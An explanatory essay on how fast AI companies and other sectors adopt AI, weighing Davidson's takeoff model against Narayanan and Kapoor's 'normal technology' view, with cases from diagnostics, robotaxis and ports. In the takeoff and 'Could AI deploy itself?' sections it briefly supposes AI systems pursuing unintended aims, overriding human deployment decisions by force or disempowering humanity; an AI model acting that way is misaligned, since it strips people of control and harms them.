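# Will regulation, cultural resistance or physical bottlenecks delay the AI industry's own use of AI?

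## Capability, adoption and the time between them

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use the AI systems they develop. Their engineers write software with AI, and their researchers use it in the experiments that lead to the next AI system. Adoption lag is the time between the arrival of an AI capability and its regular use in a given company or sector. For earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, the lag lasted decades. If the lag is short inside the AI industry, AI will speed up the development of better AI well before it changes most hospitals or banks. If laws, reluctant staff or a shortage of chips lengthen the lag, AI progress may slow.

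Researchers disagree about how long such lags last. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, expects no large lags in AI research or chip production. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Davidson's claim is about the AI industry and the essay is mostly about other industries. They also measure the lag from different starting points.

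### Three separate events

An AI system becomes able to write the tests for a piece of software. Some months later, a company starts using it routinely to write them. Later still, if at all, the company ships better software or ships it sooner. People often treat these as one event, with phrases like "AI has arrived in software testing", and most confusion about lags comes from this.

Capability means what an AI system can do at a useful level of quality and cost, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Adoption means regular use of the capability in real work, so a trial by one engineer does not count. Changes in output are separate from both and can come long after adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor take their main example from the economic historian Paul David, who studied how factories switched to electricity. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central generating station,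 electric power spread but productivity hardly changed. Factory owners who electrified found no substantial gain in efficiency until they redesigned the whole layout of the factory around the production line and changed how they supervised, hired and trained workers.

The same essay cites a study that found 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024. Most of them used it seldom, so only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours involved it. The estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which at both ends of the range works out to about 25% more output per hour of use. These figures are two years old and are not a guide to current use, but they show that the share of people who use AI can be much larger than the share of working hours in which they use it.

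### What the AI industry includes

*The AI Value Chain* (2025), a concept note from the University of Cambridge's Bennett School, describes AI as a stack of layers. The bottom layer is infrastructure, which consists of chips, other computing hardware and the cloud platforms that run AI workloads. Models sit above infrastructure, and applications sit above models. Here, the AI industry means the companies that develop frontier models (the most capable at a given time) and the chipmakers and data-centre operators that supply them. A firm that builds a legal assistant on someone else's model is a customer of this industry.

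Most of a model developer's work is digital. It consists of writing code, running experiments on computers and analysing the results. Chipmakers and data-centre operators do a good deal of digital work too, but they also etch silicon, pour concrete and connect power lines. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* uses a slightly different category, the "cognitive task", which is any part of a workflow that a person could do remotely or that the brain does. Diagnosing a fault and deciding how to fix it are cognitive tasks for a plumber, but turning the wrench is not.

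The distinction matters because improvements spread at such different speeds on either side of it. A developer with a better algorithm can run it at once on all the computers it already has. A better chip design does nothing until a fabrication plant makes the chip, and a design with smaller features may need new manufacturing equipment first. Davidson puts this into a simple equation for hardware research. If K is the physical equipment that the research employs and L the cognitive labour, the total research input is

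I = K^α × L^(1−α), with α = 0.3 as his best guess.

Doubling cognitive labour without adding equipment multiplies research input by only 2^0.7, or about 1.6. The exponent is based on cost shares for research in general, not for chip research, so the exact figure deserves little weight. For software research, Davidson's model replaces equipment with experiment compute, the computing power researchers use to test ideas, so even digital work depends on physical hardware.

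### Tasks that AI can "readily" perform

A demonstration can show that an AI system does a task in one setting with someone looking after it, without showing that an ordinary company could hand the task over. Davidson therefore counts AI as able to "readily" perform a task only if the necessary engineering and workflow changes would be profitable and organisations could make them within one year of treating them as a priority. A system that could do the job only after people had rebuilt the process around it and prepared special inputs does not meet this definition, however well it scores in a test.

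Davidson adds that AI can readily automate a task only when there is enough computing power to run AI in place of all the people who do it. If an AI system could perform half of all cognitive tasks but the available computers could run only one copy, that copy could not replace the millions of people who do those tasks.

The year in the definition is the upper limit on the necessary lag, which is the shortest time in which an organisation could put a capability to use if it made this a priority. The actual lag is the time the organisation takes, which may be longer because it has other priorities or has to wait for a regulator. Davidson's wording covers only engineering and the rearrangement of work, so it makes sense to limit the necessary lag to these and to count time spent waiting for a licence or a delivery of chips as part of the additional time in the actual lag.

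Davidson's terms count part of the delay as time before the AI is capable, rather than as lag afterwards. If a company can use a system only after three years of restructuring, then on these terms the system cannot readily perform the task until then, and the lag has not yet begun. Someone who measures from the first impressive demonstration will report a lag of three years or more for the same events. Some of the disagreement over whether AI spreads fast or slowly may come only from measuring from different starting points.

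The necessary lag could shrink as AI improves. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a post that accompanies the report, Davidson points out that the tasks within a job are connected in messy ways, and that everything around the job is set up for one person with the full context. A company that wants to use an AI system that can do a fifth of the job therefore has to reorganise the other four fifths, which normally takes decades. A system that can do nearly all of the job could take over with much smaller changes.

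Davidson also guessed in the 2023 post that about three years would separate AI that could readily automate 20% of the world's cognitive tasks from AI that could automate all of them. He guessed that actual use would take about ten years to spread from 20% of tasks to more than 95%, assuming developers succeed in making AI that does what they intend. He attributed the difference to the slow spread of any new technology, opposition from workers and organisations that stand to lose, and caution about handing decisions to machines. He thought these would affect AI research less. He was not confident of any of this, and the figures are one researcher's judgement. They are useful mainly because they show how far someone who expects fast progress in capability still expects adoption to lag.

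### Invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the same path by what people do at each stage. Invention is the development of new AI methods, and innovation is the development of products and applications that use them. Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use a technology. Diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption rises, sometimes with changes to firms, norms and laws. Narayanan's slides, which share the essay's title, *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrate the sequence with programming. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, are the invention, and an AI code editor is the innovation. People who make simple apps for themselves with AI are early adopters.

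They use "adoption" to mean a decision, but regular use is the better marker for dating a lag, because a company can decide in March and still not have changed its habits by November. They make much the same point when they insist that adoption concerns the use of software and not its availability. Even if a free product reaches everyone in a day, people will still need time to change their workflows and learn where the product fails.

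*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* restates the thesis that a long causal chain connects capability to impact. It argues that benefits and risks appear when people deploy AI, so the speed of capability growth matters less than most people suppose. This is plausible for medicine or banking but harder to apply to AI companies, where deployment can feed back into development. When a developer uses its own AI systems inside the company (internal deployment), they may take over the coding, experiments and analysis that produce the next model. Internal deployment also often precedes public release, so an outsider who dates a capability from its release may calculate a negative adoption lag for the company.

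### Regulation, cultural resistance and physical bottlenecks

Regulation means a legally binding rule that forbids, delays or sets conditions on a use of AI. The rule can be a statute, a licence requirement or an order from a court or public authority. A company's policy is not regulation, even if its managers adopted it in anticipation of future law.

Cultural resistance occurs when people who would do, approve or buy the work hold back from using AI out of distrust, dislike or fear for their position, even though using it would be profitable and legal. The profitability condition separates resistance from a lack of capability, which is the obstacle when a reviewer rejects AI-written code because it contains errors.

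A physical bottleneck is a shortage of something material, such as chips, electricity, buildings or laboratory equipment, or the time a physical process takes. Willingness and money cannot remove it quickly. Some delays have mixed causes, as when a finished data centre waits for electricity because an authority has not approved the power line. It makes sense to count such a delay under the cause whose removal would end it, which here is regulation.

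Some delays are not caused by regulation, cultural resistance or physical bottlenecks. A developer may keep a new model from its own staff because it fears what the model might do, even though no law requires this and the staff may be eager to use it. People also need time to check AI output and reorganize departments. Classifying these delays as cultural would overstate cultural resistance.

### How to date a lag

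An agent is an AI system that uses tools such as a code editor or a browser to carry out tasks with many steps. Its time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long they take a skilled human. The research organisation METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the measure describes how hard a task the agent can complete, not how long it can work alone. The test tasks are self-contained, a computer can score them, and the people who set the reference times have about as little background knowledge as a new hire would. An eight-hour horizon is therefore evidence of capability under test conditions, and the agent may not yet be able to do a company's real work.

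Suppose a software company handles 1,000 routine faults a month, and in January an agent becomes able to repair them at useful quality and cost. The company gives the agent its first few faults in April, and by the following January the agent repairs 500 a month. The lag to first use is three months and the lag to half use is twelve. Suppose also that the company's engineers could have connected the agent to their test system and set up its permissions in four months if management had made this a priority. Then four of the twelve months are necessary lag, and the other eight need an explanation. Perhaps the law required an approval, the programmers would not give up the work, the company could not rent enough computing power, or the managers were just busy with something else.

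The remaining 500 faults don't necessarily indicate a delay. METR tested an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on roughly a third of these tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the company's faults divide in a similar way, it may not be worth using the agent on more than half of them until a better one is available.

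The same test can then apply to every proposed source of delay: would it postpone a use of AI that is already possible and profitable by more than about 24 months? "Possible" rules out cases in which the AI is not good enough, and "profitable" rules out those in which checking and adjustment cost more than the use saves. The 24 months start when AI can readily perform the task. They give an organisation the year that Davidson's definition allows plus one more, so a friction that lasts longer is more than the ordinary difficulty of adopting a new tool.

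The two-year figure is still a choice, and whether two years is long depends on how fast AI improves. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that the time horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. Doubling every seven months gives about an elevenfold increase in two years. One of the paper's authors later estimated that the time horizon grew about sixfold in the nine months after publication (METR, 2026), a pace that would give the same elevenfold increase in one year, but also warned that readers overstate the precision of these measurements.

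Frictions can also pass the test together even if each fails it alone. A company that waits 10 months for a permit and then 16 months for electricity loses 26 months, but it loses only 16 if both waits start at the same time.

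## The argument that AI companies will adopt AI first

Davidson's argument that the AI industry will adopt AI before everyone else takes up only a few lines in a list of the limitations of his model of AI takeoff. He defines takeoff as the period between AI that could readily automate 20% of the world's cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. The model assumes that organisations use AI as soon as they readily can, which is false for most of the economy. Davidson thinks the error is smaller where AI speeds up its own development, because he expects no large lags in AI research or chip production. Neither deals directly with customers, so both face fewer regulations and less backlash from people who distrust AI.

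His accompanying post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, adds some reasons. AI research suits automation because there is plenty of data on how to write code and most of the work doesn't involve handling physical things. Researchers know their own tasks better than they know a lawyer's, so they will probably automate their own first. They can use a new system in their own work without marketing it to anyone, and with less regulation to satisfy. AI research will also be very valuable to automate once AI nearly matches people at all cognitive work. Davidson concludes that the use of AI within AI research will follow capability "fairly closely", unlike its use in the economy as a whole.

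Davidson put numbers on this head start. He expected that by the time AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks in the general economy, it would have automated 20% of those in AI research on a conservative guess, and 40% on a somewhat aggressive one. He also thought there was about a 15% chance that AI would become able to disempower humanity before it added $3 trillion a year to the world economy, not counting its work inside AI research. Adding that much corresponds to automating only about 6% of cognitive tasks. Davidson called this estimate especially shaky, but it suggests how uneven he thought adoption could become.

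Part of the lopsidedness would come from developers' own choices. A company with a strong new model can sell it or use it to develop the next one. Davidson suggests that some companies may prefer to improve their models for as long as this keeps accelerating their progress, and turn to the rest of the economy afterwards. He doubts they would neglect customers altogether, since sales bring in money and attract investors, and other developers could specialise in serving the market.

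### Five premises and what would refute them

The argument depends on five claims, any of which could be false while the others are true. Davidson doesn't set them out as a list, and what he says about competition comes from a different part of his report.

He assumes that internal use needs no outside approval, or at least much less than public release does. A developer can give its engineers a new model without asking anybody. The assumption would be false if a law required a licence or a government test before internal deployment, or if a regulator could halt internal use while it investigated. It would still hold under a law about public release, unless companies found it impractical to use a model that they couldn't also sell.

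An AI company also does not have to persuade customers to accept its own use of AI. A bank that replaces its advisers with AI has to win over people whose savings are at stake, whereas people who pay for a chatbot seldom know who wrote its software. This would no longer hold if large buyers refused products that contained AI-written code, or insisted that a person approve every change. The argument is weaker for chips than for software, because someone who orders processors for a whole data centre has good reason to ask how the manufacturer checked the design.

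One reason to expect AI companies to adopt AI first is that some of their staff build the AI they use. These people know where it fails, can often repair it, and don't have to explain their work to an outside supplier first. If AI researchers took up new tools no faster than programmers in other industries, that would be strong evidence against this argument. The argument also doesn't apply to a company's lawyers, recruiters and accountants, who didn't build the model and may feel about it much as their counterparts elsewhere do.

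The argument also requires the work to be digital. AI research would no longer meet this condition if progress came to depend on robots or laboratory experiments. Chip production is already partly physical, and Davidson's model includes a delay between chip research and the production of better chips. Davidson also allows that, because of lags in deployment, AI might match people at all cognitive tasks before weaker systems have had much effect on hardware. This fits badly with his expectation of no large lag in chip production. The lack of contact with customers removes only one cause of delay in a chip plant, so his argument is much stronger for AI research than for chip production.

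Finally, the argument assumes that a company that delays adopting AI will lose ground to its rivals. Davidson says only that competition could limit delays in strategically important fields. The premise would look weak if a leading developer kept a useful system from its own staff for a year and lost no ground. It would fail if the leading companies agreed to wait and could check on each other. Competition also doesn't always reward speed. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that the cautious self-driving car company Waymo has outlasted its more aggressive rival Cruise.

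### Does a short lag follow?

If all five premises are true, they most directly support the conclusion that AI companies will adopt AI before hospitals and banks do, because AI companies face fewer obstacles. They don't show that AI companies will adopt it quickly. An industry can have fewer regulations than medicine and still have many. The premises also don't rule out other causes of a long lag, such as a shortage of computing power or of people to check the AI's work. If one of these delayed AI companies by three years, they might still be the first to adopt AI, but Davidson's claim that there will be no large lag would be wrong.

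Davidson's definition of "readily" makes that claim harder to test, because it already counts up to a year of necessary lag as part of capability. The remaining empirical question is whether a company that could put a system to use within a year does so. For an AI company, this depends largely on whether managers make it a priority, and competition is supposed to ensure that they do. The argument therefore depends more on the premise about rivals than its brief mention in his report suggests.

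Computing power is left out of the lag for a different reason. Davidson counts AI as ready to automate work only if there is enough computing power, so his model treats a chip shortage as a lack of capability. Someone could therefore truthfully report that AI research has no adoption lag even while researchers wait for processors. In his simulations, a shortage of computing power for running AI rarely held automation back, but that result came from inputs he chose in 2023.

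In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson grants that a company's ability to hand a task to AI depends partly on whether it has automated the neighbouring tasks, because automation tends to standardise the work around it. His model ignores this effect, but accounting for it would probably help his argument. A developer that automated its software tests last year may be able to hand over repairing faults this year with little rearrangement, while a bank with access to the same AI system would have to start from the beginning. An early lead in adoption would therefore tend to grow.

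Davidson allowed for some lag in deploying AI within AI research. He ran his model 10,000 times with different inputs. The median takeoff lasted 2.9 years, and a fifth of takeoffs lasted more than 7.6 years. He then lengthened his personal estimate by about 30%, partly to account for this lag, which raised the 7.6-year figure to ten. The median stayed at about three years because he also raised the probability of a takeoff in under a year by about ten percentage points, mostly to allow for a sudden jump in capability.

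The 30% also covers the time people need to move to new work after AI takes over their old tasks, and chores such as gathering data. Davidson doesn't divide it among these causes. Thirty per cent of the simulated median is about ten months, so even if lags in AI research accounted for all of it, they would add well under two years. The comparison is rough, because a longer takeoff isn't the same as a lag in adopting any one tool. The estimate also leaves out unusually large efforts to slow down, such as Davidson's example of a company that delays deployment by more than six months because it fears a catastrophe. His forecast of short lags therefore covers only ordinary friction, and a long voluntary pause would not contradict it.

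### Speed limits at every stage

Narayanan and Kapoor start from the opposite presumption. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that something limits the speed of every stage between a new AI method and its effects on the economy. The stages also depend on each other. Developers learn what a product needs by watching people use it, and people use it more as it improves. With electricity, computers and the internet, this process took several decades, and they expect the same of AI. In medicine and driving, where mistakes can injure people, the need for safety slows it further.

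One of their reasons is that much of what an organisation knows is never written down, so an AI system can't learn it from documents. The cycle of using AI and improving it therefore has to happen separately in each sector, and for complex tasks perhaps in each organisation. What is learned in one place doesn't always help in another, because companies may not want to share sensitive data with an AI developer and the law may forbid it.

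Much of this applies poorly to AI companies. When a developer's own engineers use its model, the unwritten knowledge belongs to colleagues of the people who train the model, and the sensitive data is already inside the company. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AlphaZero, which learned to play chess better than any human in a few hours by playing against itself, with self-driving cars, which took over two decades because each round of learning had to be safe on real roads. AI research is closer to chess, because a failed experiment wastes money and computing time but usually harms nobody. However, an experiment costs much more than a game of chess, and it doesn't end with a score that shows whether the question was worth asking.

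Narayanan and Kapoor do discuss limits on AI research itself, but these mostly concern the supply of new ideas. The number of AI papers has been doubling in less than two years, and they are unsure whether progress has kept up. AI researchers have often crowded around popular ideas, and for decades they neglected neural networks, which later became the basis of the field. The transformer, the design behind today's large language models, has dominated for most of the last decade despite well-known limitations. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite Johan Chu and James Evans, who analysed more than a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. They also mention the cost of computing and a recent move away from sharing results openly.

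If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, an AI company could adopt every new tool on the day it arrives, run many times more experiments, and still produce mostly variations on what it already has. The company would gain less from adopting AI, but adoption would not take longer. AI might also make unfashionable ideas easy enough to try, which would reduce the crowding. Narayanan and Kapoor leave open whether research by AI will have that effect. They think automation is more likely to increase gradually than to reach a single moment at which AI starts to improve itself, and they note that AI development already relies heavily on AI. None of these views implies that AI companies will be slow to adopt AI.

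They argue that the effects of AI would be slow even if there were no limit to how fast methods could improve, because applications and diffusion are slow. This argument has some force against forecasts of sudden economic change, but very little against Davidson's claim about AI companies, because he also expects the wider economy to lag by years. He guesses that this lag will be about ten years, while they expect several decades.

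### Could AI deploy itself?

Some of that difference arises because Narayanan and Kapoor give little credit to the possibility that very capable AI would remove the obstacles to its own use. Davidson's post describes a version of this in which barriers such as regulation might keep weaker systems mostly out of use until superhuman AI convinces regulators, honestly and with good arguments, to allow wider deployment so that it can cure diseases.

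The same reasoning applies to companies. A good consultant can already make new software much easier to adopt by finding out which work to hand over, training the staff and fixing what breaks, but good consultants are scarce and expensive. AI as good as the best of them could help every company at once, learn a job by watching the person who does it now, and pass on what it learned to all its copies. Developers could offer free trials, and use AI to sell AI and to lobby against restrictions. Companies that held out would see their competitors' costs fall. The developer's wish to make money would be enough to drive all this, even if the AI had no plans of its own. Davidson separately discusses the case in which AI systems pursue aims that their developers did not intend, and override human decisions about deployment by force.

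Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that AI is an agent that determines its own future. They expect people and organisations to stay in control, mainly because poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be good business. They also predict that AI won't be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading someone to act against their own interest. Even if correct, this prediction affects only a small part of the argument, because a company that adopts a profitable tool is acting in its own interest. Their point about experiments is a stronger objection. Some knowledge, such as how a drug or an economic policy works, comes only from trials on people, and societies restrict these trials because they can harm participants. AI that improves trial design may reduce the number of trials needed, but researchers will still have to get permission and wait for the results.

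Another problem for the argument is that AI able to do much of a job but needing a lot of help to fit into a company will probably arrive well before AI that can manage its own introduction. Developers will have to adopt the weaker kind in the ordinary way, with engineers connecting it to the company's systems and learning where it goes wrong. If AI does speed up AI research, this ordinary adoption would help bring the stronger kind sooner. So the possibility that AI deploys itself is a reason to expect shorter lags in hospitals and banks later, but it is little evidence of how fast AI companies will adopt earlier systems. Davidson also makes the more modest claim that better AI may bring the actual lag down towards the necessary lag, and this could begin much earlier.

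In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) divide the wider dispute into three questions: how far current methods can go, how fast AI transforms society, and how fast capability rises. Language models drafted the report, and the researchers checked and revised it. They do not endorse any forecast. They find that some of the disagreement exists only because one person is forecasting technical capability and another is forecasting deployment or social change. But people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, also reach very different conclusions.

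Sarma and colleagues consider the degree to which AI accelerates AI research the most relevant leading indicator of how fast AI capabilities will advance. They suggest that forecasters who expect slow progress should revise their assumptions if AI comes to automate a substantial part of more than half of AI research. AI developers are in the best position to measure this, but a company may hesitate to publish such figures on its own because they could help its competitors, attract regulators or damage its reputation.

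## What slows AI in medicine, driving and other sectors

A software company can start using a new coding tool as soon as its engineers install it, but a hospital that wants a new diagnostic system has to wait for a regulator to authorise it and for insurers to decide what they will pay. The hospital then has to fit the system into its doctors' and nurses' working day.

### A diagnostic tool's path to the clinic

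The program IDx-DR examines photographs of the back of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, which can cause blindness. In 2016 the ophthalmologist Michael Abràmoff and colleagues reported in *Improved Automated Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy on a Publicly Available Dataset* that a version using neural networks caught 96.8% of the cases that needed a specialist and cleared 87% of the other patients.

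The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, wanted evidence from ordinary clinics. In 2017 the developer tried the program on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary-care sites. The program caught 87.2% of cases and cleared 90.7% of the other patients (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018, *Pivotal Trial of an Autonomous AI-Based Diagnostic System*). The trial and the earlier test on stored photographs aren't strictly comparable, because the trial checked the program against more detailed images of the eye. Still, the lower detection rate in the trial suggests why a regulator might not accept a test on stored photographs alone. The FDA authorised the program in April 2018, about two years after the research result, and allowed it to give a screening result without a doctor interpreting the image.

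Clinics could now use the program legally, but many had no simple way to get paid for it. American insurers pay by billing code, and the American Medical Association didn't introduce a code for this kind of test until January 2021. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, set a national price a year later, so clinics waited nearly four years after authorisation for dependable payment.

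The wait before 2022 counts as a regulatory delay, because the payment rules, and not any weakness in the software, made clinics lose money on every test. Someone could argue that the adoption lag began only in 2022, since a clinic that loses money on every test isn't delaying a profitable use.

Insurance payment didn't bring rapid uptake either. *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and colleagues, 2023) found only about 15,000 claims for AI diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy by June 2023. The claims database doesn't cover every patient, but that is a small number compared with the roughly 38 million Americans who have diabetes. A clinic that wants to offer the test still needs a special camera, someone to operate it, a connection to its patient records and an eye specialist who will see patients who test positive.

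According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), diagnostic systems that match human accuracy in research settings often need another three to five years for approval, clinical integration and doctor training before they are widely used. Coding assistants, by contrast, became widespread among software developers within one to four years of release.

The comparison makes software look somewhat faster than it was, because the one to four years start when a company releases a product, while the three to five years start with a research result, before there is a product to buy. The two ranges also overlap. The clear difference is that fewer people have to agree in software. A programmer could often install a coding assistant the same afternoon, while a doctor had to wait for the FDA, the insurers and the hospital's management.

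Agents that write software have also spread quickly. *Agentic Much?* (2026) estimates that between 22% and 29% of projects on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, showed signs of coding agents by February 2026. Agents were involved in most of the changes in only a small proportion of projects, so the estimate is closer to a measure of first use than of heavy use. The first update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes a survey of 26,004 developers in which just over half used AI tools daily, but most did not yet use the more agentic ones. In the same survey, 47% said they distrusted AI tools to some degree. Distrust slowed these developers much less than it would slow a hospital, because a programmer can run the code and see whether it works.

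### Driverless cars

In October 2005 five robotic vehicles completed a 132-mile desert race organised by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Google started its self-driving project in 2009. In October 2015 one of its cars drove a blind man through Austin, Texas, with nobody else on board. The project became the company Waymo, which launched a paid service around Phoenix in December 2018, with safety drivers in the cars. It opened driverless rides to the public there in October 2020.

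The first driverless taxi that any member of the public could order came fifteen years after the desert race, and only in one area. For most of that time the cars could not yet handle ordinary traffic safely, so most of the delay was not adoption lag. The 2015 ride is a better starting point, although a single trip on streets the engineers knew well is weak evidence of a useful capability. Counting from that ride gives a lag of at most five years.

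Physical friction has become easier to see since 2020. In May 2025 Waymo reported that it provided 250,000 paid trips a week with about 1,500 cars, or about 24 trips per car per day. Carrying twice as many passengers at that rate takes about twice as many cars, plus places to charge, clean and repair them. Waymo also maps each new city and tests its cars there before it carries passengers. In February 2026 it reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six US metropolitan areas. Weekly rides had grown about 60% in nine months, which is slow for a software product, though fast for a taxi company.

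Driverless taxis also need regulators' permission. In August 2023 California's regulators allowed Waymo and its rival Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Two months later a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian along the road, and the state suspended the company's driverless permits. General Motors, Cruise's owner, stopped funding the taxi business at the end of 2024. The experts whose forecasts Bengio and colleagues cite expect the deployment of autonomous vehicles to remain limited in 2030 because of cultural resistance, infrastructure requirements and regulatory pushback. Even with full approval and public trust, companies would still need to build the cars.

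### Dockworkers and automated ports

A container terminal in Rotterdam has moved containers with driverless vehicles and automated cranes since 1993. On the East and Gulf coasts of the United States, the dockworkers' union, the International Longshoremen's Association, has kept full automation out. The contract it signed in 2018 banned terminals and equipment that work without human involvement. In October 2024 its members struck for three days over pay and automation. The contract they approved in February 2025 keeps that ban until September 2030, although employers can still introduce machines that people partly control.

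A twelve-year ban is far longer than the two-year threshold, but it counts as resistance only where automation would save money, which isn't certain. The US Government Accountability Office (2024) found in *Port Infrastructure* that ports reported mixed effects from the automation they had adopted. Even without the ban, employers would have had little reason to install machines that cost more than they saved.

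The union was also in an unusually strong position because ships have to unload somewhere on the coast, a strike stops the work at once, and it bargains for dozens of ports. Employees whose company can move their work to another office or country would find it harder to win a similar ban.

Elsewhere, staff are keener on AI than their employers are. For *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) interviewed 32 managers and specialists at 27 Australian energy, water and communications organisations. These organisations operate under strict security laws and are very cautious about officially adopting AI. Yet interviewees at 26 of them described widespread use of unapproved AI tools. One estimated that close to 80 or 90% of people used them. The only organisation that had seen no such use had blocked unapproved tools early and comprehensively.

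These are managers' impressions, not measurements, but they show that strict rules delay some uses of AI more than others. The rules had done little to stop staff from using public chatbots informally for everyday work such as writing reports, with a person involved throughout. Nobody described unapproved agents or unapproved AI in safety-critical systems, and uses that would change how a power company operates still had to go through the official process.

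### Some delays are justified

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. Epic, the largest American supplier of electronic health records, offered hospitals a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model came with record software they already had, so they needed no new equipment, and they did not have to wait for FDA authorisation.

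Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) then tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. When comparing a patient who developed sepsis with one who did not, the model gave the higher score to the one with sepsis 63% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%, and Epic had reported between 76% and 83%. At the researchers' alert threshold, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, despite raising alerts in 18% of all stays. Only about one in eight of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

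The results come from one hospital system, and the model may have done better elsewhere. Epic later revised it and advised hospitals to train it on their own data before using it. But a hospital that had spent a year testing the original model on its own patients would have made the better decision, even though it would have looked like a slow adopter. Time spent finding out whether a tool works is part of the necessary lag, and if the tool doesn't work, the testing hasn't delayed anything useful.

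AI agents raise a similar problem for companies that write software for safety-regulated products. For *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026), Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies about using AI in software development. In regular work, seven companies used nothing more advanced than assistants that help programmers, four gave agents limited tasks such as reviewing code or analysing faults, and one ran several agents together. Engineers at four of the 12 companies had built or tested more advanced agents that they did not use in regular work.

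One of these four was a safety-regulated company whose experimental agents worked through possible malfunctions, rated how severe each would be and produced a table of safety requirements. The company needed documented limits on the agents' behaviour before it could use them for safety work, but it could not get these because the same input can produce different outputs. Software tests did not solve the problem, since code can pass every test and still not do what the engineers intended.

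The interviewees also said that agents lacked information, much of which was spread across separate documents and databases or concerned programming languages that only one company used. Some companies could not send confidential material to an outside supplier, so they ran smaller, weaker models on their own computers. The company that had gone furthest had its work on a single cloud platform and not much old software, but people there still had to check whether the output made sense.

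The sample is small, and the researchers recruited through professional networks, which favoured people who already knew about AI. The study is still useful for a comparison with AI developers because both groups do the same digital work, writing software. But a company whose software controls a dangerous machine needs stronger evidence before it lets an agent write the code. Where the checks were good enough, the gains could be large. One company said its code-review agents had cut the time needed to resolve faults from days or weeks to hours.

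### How managers respond to the prospect of regulation

A law may slow adoption before it forbids anything, because managers who expect new rules may change their plans. Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2019), in *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?*, tested this in a survey experiment with more than a thousand US managers in health care, transport and retail. Every manager first read that early adopters of AI had begun to benefit from it. The control group then read about bias, transparency, safety and privacy, with no mention of law. The other managers read about one of four kinds of regulation:

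- a general AI law, based on the Algorithmic Accountability Act that Congress was considering at the time
- the approach of the federal agency responsible for their own industry
- existing law on matters such as negligence and discrimination
- California's law on data privacy

Managers who read about a general AI law planned to use AI in about 16% fewer business processes than the control group. Reading about rules from their industry's own agency had a smaller effect. The control group had also read about the dangers of AI, so the difference probably reflects the prospect of regulation and not just a reminder of those dangers.

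The general law also led managers to shift about three percentage points of their AI budget to developing a strategy, mostly from the funds for training employees and buying AI software. Regulation reduced planned adoption in health care and retail but not in transport, and it affected firms with revenue under $10 million more than larger ones.

Managers stated these intentions in 2019, before the release of ChatGPT, after reading a short text. A 16% cut in planned uses doesn't show how long the remaining uses would take, or whether the managers would bring the others back once they understood the law. It does make it plausible that uncertainty about rules holds firms back. In 2026 the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, also listed uncertainty about legal and data-protection requirements among the difficulties firms face, along with the cost of AI and the trouble of fitting it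 into existing systems, according to IT-Online's *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations* (2026).

### Could regulation block automation altogether?

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, consider AI that can replace most human labour. They judge it "unlikely" that regulation could stop such AI from pushing world economic growth above 30% a year, though they don't rule it out.

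Regulators would have some advantages, because training a leading model takes huge amounts of computing power and large data centres are hard to hide. Governments could restrict the biggest training runs, ban AI from working unsupervised in places such as courtrooms and hospitals, or interpret copyright so strictly that developers could not get enough training data. Erdil and Besiroglu think a visible disaster could frighten people into such measures.

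Erdil and Besiroglu expect the incentives to develop and use AI to be stronger than the pressure to restrict it. AI that could do most jobs would be worth far more than any recent invention, and governments that saw it as a source of military power would be reluctant to fall behind. Evading the rules would also become cheaper. They cite two estimates of how fast better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given result, with halving times of nine and 16 months. Over six years, the first would cut the requirement by a factor of about 250 and the second by a factor of more than 20. A limit on large training runs would therefore cover fewer and fewer of the relevant projects unless governments kept lowering it and monitoring more computers.

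Erdil and Besiroglu's main historical example is England's attempt to keep the technology of the Industrial Revolution to itself. England banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted the export of machinery, but people smuggled out workers, machines and blueprints from the 1780s to the 1840s, and England eventually repealed the bans. They expect AI regulation to work more like nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons imperfectly, than like the regulation of nuclear power.

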